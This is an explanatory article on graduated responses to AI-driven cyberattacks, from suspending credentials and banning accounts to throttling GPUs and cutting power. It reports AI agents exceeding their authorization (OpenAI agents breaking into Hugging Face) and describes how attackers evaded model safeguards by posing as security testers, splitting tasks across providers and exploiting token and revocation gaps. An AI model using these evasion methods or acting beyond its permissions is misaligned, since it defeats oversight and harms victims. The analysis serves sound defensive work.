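# Graduated responses to AI-driven cyberattacks: from suspending credentials to cutting power

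## What an AI-driven attack needs, and who can take it away

In an AI-driven cyberattack, an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the actions, with or without a human directing it. The agent runs on computing power, and whoever supplies that power can withdraw it by degrees. A cloud company can suspend a single customer's key, while the operator of a data centre can cut the electricity to a whole building. These countermeasures are steps in a graduated response, and they differ in what they stop, how easily a defender can undo them, and how much they harm people and services that have no part in the attack.

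### Why an agent stops when its computing stops

An AI agent is usually a language model joined to a program that gives it tools. The program sends the model a description of the task, and the model returns text that names a next action, such as scanning a server or trying a password. The program carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model picks another. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* lists analyzing target systems, writing exploit code and sifting stolen data among the jobs that agents can take over from teams of skilled hackers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in a position paper that "AI agent" has no settled definition. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite that paper in a report on detection for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

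Before each action in this loop, the model must compute an answer, generally on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. For example, LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented in June 2025, queried a language model for its commands during the attack. Such a program can do little once it loses access to the model.

Cutting off the agent does not undo what it has already done. The attacker still has any stolen passwords, and ordinary malware that the agent left on a victim's server keeps running without a model. A second copy of the agent on other machines also keeps running. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect AI-powered malware that works inside a victim's network with little or no contact with its operator. In that case, the computing power to cut off may be the victim's own.

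### AI-driven attacks in late 2026

On November 16, 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the operators used a system Google calls exploit_agent. It compares widely used software before and after a vendor's patch, works out the flaw from the difference, then writes and runs an exploit. Data on the operators' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the report behind the story, describes the case as part of a wider move from basic prompting to autonomous groups of agents. Speed is the obvious gain for the attacker. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under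 Six Hours* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a criminal group used several agents together to harvest thousands of credentials (the keys, passwords and tokens that prove to a system who is making a request) in under six hours.

Much of the software is free. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, count twenty related incidents that vendors disclosed in about three weeks of November, and stress that many unrelated operators use ARTEX, an open-source attack framework with hundreds of modified copies. Both work for Wiz, which sells cloud security, and disclosed incidents are a poor measure of the total, but their findings point in the same direction as Google's. People are still involved. In several of the cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, summarised in The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026), agents did the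 reconnaissance, the break-in and the theft, while humans mostly chose targets and reviewed what was stolen. An attack may also have no human attacker. OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which IAPS's *Preparing for Offensive Cyber Agents* treats as the first known case of its kind.

### Three ways to supply an attack

An attacker can get a model and the chips to run it in three ways, and the choice largely determines who can interfere.

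**A closed model through its developer's API.** The developer of a closed model keeps the model's parameters private and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The customer identifies itself with a credential, such as an API key. Many systems then issue a session token, a temporary credential that can stay valid after the key is revoked. The developer can see the most of anyone on this route, because the requests and answers pass through its systems and it holds the account and payment details. It can revoke the key or close the account. A cloud company that hosts the developer's model could stop the attack only by cutting off the developer, along with all the developer's other customers.

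In September 2025, Anthropic disrupted an operation by a group it designated GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about thirty organisations, and Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think the group made itself vulnerable by running the whole operation through one company, which could see the wider campaign. They also criticise Anthropic for not explaining how it measured the percentage, or whether it counted the human effort of building the attack system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of further operations that the company found and disrupted, run by criminals, politically motivated individuals and suspected state groups.

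However, a developer can see only the activity on its own systems, and attackers have begun to split their work between companies. One campaign against the Mexican government combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, a combination of two models succeeded at generating malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% for models used alone. When the work is split, each developer sees only part of it, and that part may look like ordinary programming.

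When an attacker runs an open-weight model on rented or stolen cloud machines, the cloud provider has the most options for intervening. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, so the developer can't see the attack or revoke access. The cloud provider can suspend credentials, throttle the workload (slow it without stopping it), isolate a machine (disconnect it from the network but leave it powered), or close the account. However, it sees less than a developer hosting its own model would. The provider knows who pays, which chips the customer uses and how heavily, and where traffic goes, but it does not ordinarily read what a customer's model writes. It has to infer an attack from outward signs, such as a sudden order for GPUs. Identity checks help only a little, because even the major providers mostly verify that a customer can pay.

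When an attacker runs AI on stolen computing, the cloud provider's customer is the victim. Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, of installing an open-weight model inside cloud environments it had already breached. The provider then sees a legitimate customer's account. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) points out that detection in such a case depends more on the victim's own controls, and that research institutions that already use a lot of computing may overlook the extra load. If the victim finds the unauthorised workload, it can stop it with the least damage. Resetting the stolen password is not enough, because servers the intruder started earlier keep running. If the provider closes the account instead, it shuts down the victim's research along with the agent.

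Attackers also steal access to AI services. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an intruder who used a leaked token from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to set up AI services and powerful machines in a victim's cloud, and then looked for more GPUs. The victim gets the bill and may discover the intrusion that way.

**Hardware the attacker owns.** Neither the model developer nor a cloud provider can cut off an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider this more worrying than attacks from the cloud, and open models are already good enough to make it practical. In April 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.1 outscored Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability analysis.

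The attack still depends on some physical services. If the machines are in rented data-centre space, the building operator knows who rents it and how much electricity it draws, and can cut the power, cooling or network connection. An internet provider can see the volume and destinations of the traffic, though not the content of encrypted messages, and can block the traffic. An electricity utility sees little more than the load on a meter. A server with eight AI chips draws around ten kilowatts, which is normal for a workshop or an office, so the utility would need someone else to tell it which customer to disconnect.

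The state can combine these partial views. It can also order companies to act or seize the machines, but only within its jurisdiction. If the machines are spread over several countries, it needs help from each one, and a government is unlikely to help if the attacker works for it.

Real operations mix these sources. Otto reports that the exploit_agent system used frontier and locally hosted models together. If a developer had closed the operators' account, the system would have lost some of its ability, but the local models would have kept running.

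### The phased response that IAPS proposed

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI agent that can run a multi-stage attack by itself. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, the main IAPS study of such systems (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, March 2026), sets a demanding standard for what it calls HACCAs. They must be able to conduct multi-stage campaigns without meaningful human direction, at a level comparable to today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers. The minimum is an operation that would occupy ten experienced hackers for several months and cost up to $1 million. The agent must also be able to sustain its attack against well-defended networks. Google's November case shows unattended exploitation, which is part of this definition, but it does not by itself show an agent keeping up a campaign of that length against strong defences.

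The institute sorts countermeasures into four layers. *Delay* slows the spread of dangerous capabilities, *defend* hardens the targets, *detect* finds the agents, and *disrupt* degrades or stops an operation that is under way. Disruption includes withdrawing computing power, attacking the agent's communications, and feeding it inputs that make its model malfunction. Withdrawing computing power depends heavily on detection, since nobody can switch off machines they have not identified.

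Within disruption, IAPS suggests that defenders reserve more drastic steps for stronger evidence. Once providers have traced an operation to particular machines, they could respond to early signs with milder steps such as suspending credentials or throttling GPUs. Drastic physical steps against power, network access or cooling would require sufficient evidence of major risk. One such step is the on-site emergency power-off, which immediately cuts electricity to a room or building, including its backup supply. The institute leans towards physical controls because a capable agent might sabotage digital ones.

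Graduated responses start with weaker steps so that mistakes made on thin evidence do little harm. A developer that wrongly suspends a key can issue another, but an operator that wrongly cuts power to a building may interrupt a hospital's records system. Stepping up means that a defender moves from a weaker step to a stronger one. This can cause escalation, in which the conflict itself grows because the attacker, the agent or another state reacts.

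The proposal takes up only a few sentences of a long study and does not specify what counts as an early sign or how much evidence is enough. IAPS describes its countermeasures as starting points for research rather than validated solutions, and calls for work on which ones are effective and how they interact. It adds that narrow steps are feasible only where defenders can locate the malicious activity precisely.

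The institute expects an agent to be easier to disrupt decisively before it has spread across providers and countries, but the scheme's strongest steps must wait for evidence. By the time a defender can justify cutting the power to one building, the agent may have copies in several others. Stopping it therefore depends more on the easy early steps than their mildness suggests.

### The steps compared

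The table lists steps roughly from mild to drastic, but a broader step can be easier to undo than a narrower one. Disconnecting a whole site from the network affects every tenant, but the operator can leave the machines running and restore the connection later. Closing one account affects a single customer, who may permanently lose data if the provider deletes it. The right order also depends on how the attacker gets access to the AI, because suspending a developer's key does nothing against someone running an open-weight model at home.

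| Step | Who acts | What stops | What continues | How reversible | Who else is hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a credential | Model developer, cloud provider or victim | New logins or requests with that credential | Some session tokens, running workloads, access through other credentials | Easily, with a new credential | Legitimate software that uses the same credential |
| Throttle the chips | Cloud provider or owner of the machines | Nothing outright; the agent works more slowly | The attack, at a lower pace | Very easily | Other work on the same chips |
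| Close an account | Model developer or cloud provider | Access and workloads under that account | Agents at other providers, malware already in victims' networks | Partly; deleted data may be gone | The account's other users, or the victim if the attacker stole it |
| Isolate a machine | Cloud provider, building operator or owner | Contact between that machine and the network | Computing on the machine, copies elsewhere | Easily | Users of services on that machine |
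| Cut a site's network | Building operator or network operator | Outside traffic to and from the site | Computing inside the site, copies elsewhere | Fairly easily | Every tenant at the site and their customers |
| Cut the cooling | Building operator | Computing, once the machines overheat and shut down | The attack until then, copies elsewhere | Slowly; heat may damage hardware | Everyone who shares the cooling system |
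| Disconnect the site from the grid | Electricity utility | Supply from outside | Computing on batteries and generators | Fairly easily if backup power holds | The whole site, and possibly its neighbours |
| Emergency power-off | Building operator | All computing in the room or building | Copies elsewhere, malware already in victims' networks | Slowly; restarts take time and may reveal lost data | Every tenant in the room or building |

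## Suspending credentials and closing accounts

The mildest steps withdraw permission without touching the machines. Providers can suspend a credential or close an account quickly. The effect depends on what other credentials the attacker has already collected and whether the account belongs to the attacker.

### What a provider can do to a key or an account

Suspending a credential disables it, but the owner can switch it back on. Revoking it is permanent, so the owner needs a new one. To rotate a credential, the owner issues a replacement, moves legitimate software over to it and retires the old one. Rotation causes little disruption, but it fails if the attacker can also steal the replacement. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes criminals who offered cheap AI access and got customers to install malware disguised as an AI client. The malware kept looking for new login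 sessions on the victim's computer, so a reset gave the criminals a fresh credential.

A defender can also leave a credential active but limit what it can do. For example, a key might work with only one model, or only up to a daily spending limit.

An account holds many credentials, along with the customer's machines, data and bills. Suspending the account freezes all of this while the provider investigates, and terminating it ends the relationship. When AI developers ban a customer, they usually terminate the account and refuse to take the customer back, which works only if they recognise the customer next time.

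Developers can also intervene without suspending credentials. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the company now blocks individual requests on its most capable models when it detects prohibited work such as ransomware development. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that operators can use the Agent Kill Switch, a commercial tool from Salesforce's MuleSoft, to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. The tool then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft promises that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the company is describing its own product. Such a tool could help a company stop its own agents, as OpenAI had to in July 2026, but not a criminal's agent on somebody else's system.

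### After the key is disabled

Systems issue session tokens for safety, because a stolen token expires by itself, while a stolen key may work for years. But a token can keep working after its key has stopped working. The security company Netskope warned customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, about this in 2019.

According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, temporary credentials last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. Sessions under a role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily, last one hour by default, and customers can extend them to 12 hours.

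A deleted key may not stop working at once, because a large cloud keeps its permission records on many servers and a change has to reach all of them. AWS tells customers that a policy update might take a few minutes to take effect. NHI Management Group, which sells courses on machine credentials, points out that an attacker can use the delay after a key is deleted to create new credentials.

Suppose an attacker steals a company's key and uses it at 09:50 to obtain a 12-hour session token. The company suspends the key at 10:00. Unless somebody denies the token separately, it works until 21:50. The table also includes a second token, which the attacker obtains before the suspension takes full effect.

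| Time | Event | What the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The attacker obtains a 12-hour token with the stolen key | The key and the token |
| 10:00 | The company suspends the key | The token, and the key wherever the change has not arrived |
| 10:02 | The attacker obtains another 12-hour token from a server with old records | Two tokens, valid until 21:50 and 22:02 |
| 10:30 | The company denies all tokens issued before 10:30 | Any other credentials or machines the attacker set up after breaking in |

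An agent can do a lot in nearly twelve hours. In one intrusion described in Anthropic's September report, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud in roughly three hours. Expiry doesn't always end an attacker's access either. A Russian espionage group in the same report used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access tokens automatically.

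An account owner can cut an AWS session short by adding a rule that denies everything to tokens issued before a chosen time. The tokens stay valid until they expire, but the rule works because AWS checks the permissions behind them at every request. AWS's terminology is confusing on this point. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke a token before it expires, while *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* gives instructions for revoking credentials, by which it means denying their permissions.

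This rule doesn't block requests that an attacker signs with the original key, and suspending the key doesn't block the tokens, so the company needs to do both. It should suspend the key first, give the change time to spread, and then deny the tokens. AWS's button for revoking a role's sessions blocks only sessions that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. If the company presses the button first and suspends the key ten minutes later, the attacker can open a new session in between.

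A company cannot always cut off access by removing permissions. AWS does not let anyone change the permissions of an account's root user, the identity that comes with the account and has full control over it, or of certain tokens created while signed in as that user. Some resources also have their own access lists. If a storage bucket's list names a particular user, that user may still have access to the bucket after the company removes their general permissions, unless the company explicitly denies it.

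Human delay probably matters more than any of this. NHI Management Group reports that 91.6% of exposed secrets are still valid five days after the owner is warned. The group sells courses, so the figure deserves some caution, but even a much lower one would make a propagation delay of a few minutes look minor.

### Leaked keys and delegated credentials

When AWS finds a customer's key in public, for example in code on GitHub, it can attach a quarantine policy to the user the key belongs to, without waiting for the customer to act. The policy denies a list of actions that thieves often want, such as starting new virtual machines or creating new users and keys. The key remains active, so a thief can still use it for any action it allowed before that the policy doesn't deny, which may include reading the customer's files. Machines that are already running keep running.

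This is a compromise to help customers whose own systems depend on the leaked key. It works best against an attacker who wants the account for its computing power, and may not affect an agent that is already copying data.

Agents complicate revocation further because they delegate. A lead agent may split an attack into parts and start sub-agents, each with a credential derived from the lead agent's. These credentials can outlive the lead agent's, for the same reason that a session token can outlive a key, so a defender who revokes only the lead agent's credential may not stop the sub-agents.

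AWS offers a partial way to stop sessions that start other sessions. An organisation can require each first session to carry a source identity, a label that nobody can change afterwards and that passes to every later session in the chain. Denying requests that carry that label stops the whole chain without interrupting other users of the same roles. Session names are less reliable for this because they can change from one session to the next. The organisation has to turn on source identities before the incident, and they do not extend to sub-agents that hold keys from other companies.

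When several companies are involved, it may also be unclear who can revoke which credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current agent protocols can establish that somebody technically authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the authority had the right to do so. A provider that finds a hostile sub-agent can refuse its requests, but may have no way to find out who could stop the other agents.

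### The GTG-1002 bans

The espionage campaign by the group GTG-1002 is the best-known case in which a developer closed accounts to stop an AI-driven attack. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and immediately began investigating. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of its targets.

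After detecting the attack, Anthropic took roughly ten days to work out the extent of the operation, banning accounts throughout. A later summary mistakenly gives this as the time Anthropic took to detect the attack. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so its account does not show how long the attackers went unnoticed.

To look harmless, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also broke the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because the activity was sustained, reaching thousands of requests at its peak, at several operations per second.

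In one example from Anthropic, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, write an exploit, break in and survey the internal network, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Extracting and sorting a database took another two to six hours. If an account stayed open into the second week of the ten days, its operators could have repeated the whole sequence many times. Anthropic does not disclose how many accounts it closed in total or on the first day.

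Investigators may have reason not to close every account at once, because a ban warns the attacker and may end their view of the operation. Anthropic does not say whether this influenced its timing. Its phrase "as they were identified" suggests that it banned each account once it had the evidence, which would mean that the investigation was slow and the bans were quick.

The bans stopped the group from using Claude but left it with what it had already gained. During one extraction, Claude had created a hidden user account on the victim's system for later use. Anthropic also found evidence that the operators handed lasting access to other teams after the first intrusion. Only the victims could remove that access, so notifying them was as much a part of the response as the bans.

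### Account bans in 2026

Bans for cyber misuse have become routine. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, excluding those with too little detail to classify. About 80% had misused Claude Code. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

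The study also helps explain why an investigation can take days. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used thirty attack techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated medium. Several low-risk accounts used more. The group differed in how it chained the techniques together, which a provider can see only by looking at a whole series of sessions.

Anthropic's September report describes the best-documented bans of 2026. One concerned GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, at least two of whom were undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations and ran a vulnerability research program that continued while they were away. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in network appliances in one month. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity,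 but the group presumably still has the exploits it finished.

Anthropic also banned accounts linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of the company's customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over forty organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A developer can shut out such an affiliate with one ban, but somebody still has to cancel the stolen tokens at each organisation.

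These are Anthropic's reports of its own successes, and it is hard to judge from them how well bans work. The company says it disrupted the activity in each case, but it seldom says how long an account had been active, and it gives no overall figure for how many of the people it banned came back.

### A stolen key that belongs to a customer

In several of these cases the attackers used stolen AI keys, so they did not need accounts of their own. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys during their break-ins and moved their own work onto them. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A hacktivist who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software found keys in publicly available software packages, checked that they worked and switched between them, so that its requests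 mixed with those of the rightful owners. By the end, one actor had gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets.

A stolen key lets an attacker use computing for free and makes the activity look like the customer's. Closing the customer's account punishes the victim, and it does less to stop the attacker than closing the attacker's own account would, because an attacker with other stolen keys can switch to one of those. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, automatically switched to each victim's keys as it obtained them.

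Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) describes a trade in this kind of access and covers incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, responded to that year. LLMJacking is the theft of access to large language models, for the thief's own use or for resale. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

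In the largest case, a thief supplying Jet Night, an underground service that resells model access, made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in costs, according to *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026). That is an average of at least 17 calls and over $30 every second. Requests can come much faster in short bursts. In a May 2026 case that the security company CrowdStrike investigated, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 in two minutes (Business Standard, 2026). At that rate, disabling a key three minutes late would let through about 300,000 more requests.

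Suspending the stolen key is clearly right here. The customer loses service until they install a new key, which is a minor loss compared with the bill. Suspension also hurts the thieves' business somewhat. Jet Night has announced several outages to its subscribers, and Markovic reports that the likely cause was victims discovering the thefts and revoking their keys. However, the service evidently found new keys and came back.

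Some thieves also prepare for stolen credentials to be revoked. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an attacker in Google's report who used a method called "burn and rotate", creating and deleting short-lived service accounts while watching the victim's billing page. A service account is an identity for a program rather than a person. By the time a defender traces the abuse to one of these accounts, the account may no longer exist, so the defender has to find and disable the credential used to create them.

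Restricting credentials in advance would prevent more of the damage. Sugue lists Google's recommendations, which include limiting each key to particular models and uses, setting spending caps, and treating any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical incident. The last matters because several victims had never switched on the services that the thieves used. At the average rate of spending in the Jet Night case, a daily cap of $10,000 would have stopped the thief in about five minutes, even if nobody had noticed the theft. It would also have stopped the customer's own AI systems for the rest of the day, so a company that depends on them might prefer a higher cap and an alarm.

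Narrowing a credential's permissions fails if the attacker can expand them again. In CrowdStrike's case, the account's settings initially blocked the intruder from the AI models. But the intruder obtained temporary credentials, gained further permissions and completed the provider's access requirements in the customer's name.

### One credential for many workloads

Innocent customers also suffer when many programs share a credential. A company may use a single role for its website, overnight backups and customer-service chatbot. If an attacker gets into the chatbot and the company revokes the role's sessions, all three lose access. AWS warns that this procedure cuts off every current user of the role and can cause people to lose unsaved work. Legitimate programs can log in again immediately if they are designed to do so.

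If the logs show which session is hostile, an AWS customer can block that session, user or source identity without blocking the whole role. This takes longer than blocking the role, and the attack continues while somebody reads the logs. AWS's *Revoke user access* recommends automating nearly all the steps when a known person's credentials are compromised. Companies that give each workload its own credential mostly avoid this trade-off, because suspending one key stops only one program.

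Suspending a shared credential harms more people when it belongs to a supplier. GTG-50020 planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment and obtained the keys, issued by several model developers, that the vendor used for its live service. Each developer could have suspended the vendor's key within minutes, but that would probably have cut off service to all of the vendor's customers. In such a case, it makes sense for the developer to phone the vendor first and agree to rotate the key quickly, unless the attack is already causing serious harm.

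### Coming back under another name

Closing an attacker's own account harms almost nobody else, but it stops the attacker only until they open another. Several groups in Anthropic's September report hid their identities with foreign phone numbers, virtual private networks and rotating accounts. An attacker can also avoid registration by buying access from a reseller. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month, less than a comparable legitimate subscription, for what it advertises as unlimited use of the most advanced models. If a banned attacker can resume work just by paying that price, the ban is only a minor obstacle.

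The main argument for verifying who customers are, and not only that they can pay, is that a banned customer would need a new identity as well as a new email address to open another account. Providers could also connect accounts that belong to the same person and close them together, and investigators would have a name to start from. Identity checks could be most useful for customers who rent large numbers of GPUs, because a cloud provider has little other information about them.

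But determined criminals can get past identity checks. GTG-50020 had an automated system for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces. It solved the puzzles meant to keep out bots, completed the identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later. The group also ran copies of verification pages that relayed everything to the real ones, so when victims completed a genuine check of their own documents, the criminals captured the verified session. The same methods could presumably work against a cloud provider. A state-backed group could also register a real company.

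Checks at registration also don't stop attackers from using stolen keys, because the rightful owner has already passed those checks. As theft and resale grow, stricter registration may push attackers towards using other people's accounts, and acting against those accounts does more collateral harm.

The privacy objection to identity checks is serious. A provider that collects passports has to store them or pay someone else to, and intruders who misuse AI also steal identity records in bulk. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and ShinyHunters affiliates took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from a technology company. Identity checks would also link people's names to what they ask an AI model. Journalists and dissidents may have good reasons to avoid that, particularly where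 a government can demand the provider's records.

Others would lose access because they can't produce the right papers. Students, small firms and people in countries whose documents a provider can't verify would have more trouble passing the checks than a well-funded attacker with a front company. So it seems reasonable to make the checks depend on what the customer wants to do. Ordinary chatbot use hardly justifies a passport scan, but stricter checks could be justified when a new customer orders several hundred GPUs or someone asks to use a model for penetration testing.

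### The wrongly banned researcher

Security researchers are most at risk of a mistaken ban because their work looks like an attack. They scan systems, write exploits and test stolen passwords, all with the owner's permission. The GTG-1002 attackers also claimed to be doing authorized testing, so a provider can't accept that explanation on a customer's word alone, even when it is true.

Outside evidence of good character can also mislead a provider. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into and extorted, through HackerOne, a site where companies reward people who report security flaws. A provider that accepted a record of such rewards as proof of honest work could have approved this person.

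Anthropic verifies researchers beforehand. According to Guru and colleagues, it now routes higher-risk work common to attackers and defenders through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders keep using its models. This is a narrower form of identity check that most customers don't face. It is less helpful to independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them, and an approved researcher's account would be valuable to an attacker who stole it.

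Nobody has published good figures on how often developers ban researchers by mistake. Anthropic's transparency reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act cover enforcement and complaint handling, but only for certain features of Claude.ai. Most of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed had misused Claude Code.

When the evidence is ambiguous, a provider should suspend the account, keep its data and have a person hear the customer's explanation before terminating anything. Suspension cuts off an attacker's access as quickly as a permanent ban, while an honest researcher loses some working days rather than the account. After either a suspension or a ban, the provider still has to invalidate any session tokens the account has issued.

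## Throttling GPUs and locking chips

Throttling slows a suspect's work without stopping it, which gives the defender time to investigate and disrupts an innocent customer less than suspending their account would. The attacker may not notice at first, because a busy server also responds slowly.

### Four ways to slow a model

A developer that sells access through an API can limit how many requests a customer sends per minute. Many limits also count tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A limit slows an agent only if it is below the agent's usual pace. An agent that acts every 20 seconds sends three requests a minute, so a limit of ten has no effect, while a limit of one makes it take three times as long. The thief who supplied Jet Night made at least 17 calls per second and would have hit almost any limit. But limits usually apply to a key or an account, so an attacker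 with twenty stolen keys from different customers can send twenty times as many requests.

A cloud provider can lower a customer's quota, the number of GPUs the account may use. This normally blocks new machines but doesn't stop running ones, so the provider must also shut some down to slow an attack in progress. With fewer GPUs, an attacker can run fewer copies of the agent at once. A large model needs several GPUs to hold its parameters. If it needs eight and the quota allows four, the attacker must use a smaller model or a compressed version.

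Whoever controls the machines can also cap a GPU's power or lower its clock speed with a single command in Nvidia's ordinary management software. The fourth method, so far only a proposal, is a circuit inside the chip that would slow it on a signed order and that no software on the machine could reach.

Ma and Forzani (2026) give the most detailed version in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, written at Princeton. They point out that a throttled operator can either keep the same model and wait longer for each answer, or keep up the pace by switching to a weaker model that needs less computing. Slower answers give the defender time, while a weaker model may fail against a well-protected target.

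### Why a power cap may change nothing

Power caps slow language models less than one might expect. A model first reads its whole input in one pass, called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time, called decode. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, so a power cap, which slows those units, also slows prefill. During decode, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time while the chip loads the model's parameters from memory, so slowing them has less effect.

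In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested power caps on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU rated at 700 watts. They ran five small models of different designs, each with about 4 billion parameters, and lowered the cap in steps from 700 to 280 watts. When a model generated one answer at a time, its speed changed by less than 3%, because the chip drew no more than about 280 watts even without a cap. The cap limited the chip only when it was generating many long answers at once, and then it cut some models' speed by up to 44%. Lowering the clock rate directly had little more effect. For short single answers, three of the five models kept their speed at a fifth of the full clock rate.

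These results are discouraging for a defender who wants to slow one agent on a rented GPU, but the models were small and the researchers used a software mode that leaves the chip idle between operations. A larger model in a better-tuned system would probably slow down sooner. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 cards. On mathematics problems, the model generated about 48 tokens a second with each card capped at 600, 500 or 400 watts, but was 3.1 times slower at 300 watts.

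A defender who lowers the cap step by step may therefore see no effect at first and then a sudden, large one. The right setting depends on the model, the chip and the load, so finding it requires measuring how fast the model generates output. The owner of the machines can do that, but a cloud provider that doesn't read its customers' output would have to guess. The cap is also a software setting, so an agent with administrator rights on the machine may be able to raise it.

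### Clusters that cut their power on request

The best evidence that data centres can carry out such orders quickly comes from the electricity industry, which wants large AI sites to use less power when supply is short. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, describe a May 2025 trial on 256 GPUs in a commercial Oracle data centre in Phoenix. On two days, software from Emerald AI, where most of them work, cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours, lowering it over 15 minutes. It capped GPUs, paused jobs and moved GPUs between jobs. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs in total, no job slowed by more than its agreed limit, which ranged from zero to 50%.

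A trial in London in December 2025 cut power faster. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) reports that a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 GPUs received 22 orders over five days, some without warning, and met all of more than 200 power targets. It cut its power use by 30% within 40 seconds of one surprise order, and by 40% within about a minute of another. It held reductions of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours. Nvidia lists further trials in Chicago, Virginia and Portland. Parker's *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (2026) reports that the three companies formed an alliance in September 2026 to promote data centres that can adjust their power use.

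Some operators can already slow a cluster within a minute of an outside signal. However, the software protects the kind of work that a defender would want to slow. In Phoenix it exempted real-time inference, in which models answer live requests, and an AI agent sends such a request to get its next action. In London the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their performance while the others gave up power. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) finds a similar gap in a simulation, where clusters training models could go down to 52% of their normal power but the adjustable part of inference only to 78%. Live requests had to keep their full speed. A defender can drop that condition, but must first identify the hostile job and give it the lowest priority.

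One technique from these trials could help the attacker. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, moved 10% of live inference traffic from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois during a winter peak. This reduces demand on the Virginia grid while the models keep answering requests. An operator who used the same system against an attack might meet the target for reducing power while the agent kept running in another state.

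### Slowing the chip from inside

Ma and Forzani assume a much stronger adversary than a grid operator has to worry about. This adversary may be an AI agent, a malicious person or both. The agent can run any code on the machine and interfere with its operating system, and the person may have physical possession of the chip, but neither can alter the chip's circuits. A software cap is useless against such an adversary, so Ma and Forzani put the throttle in the chip's memory system, where no program can see or change it.

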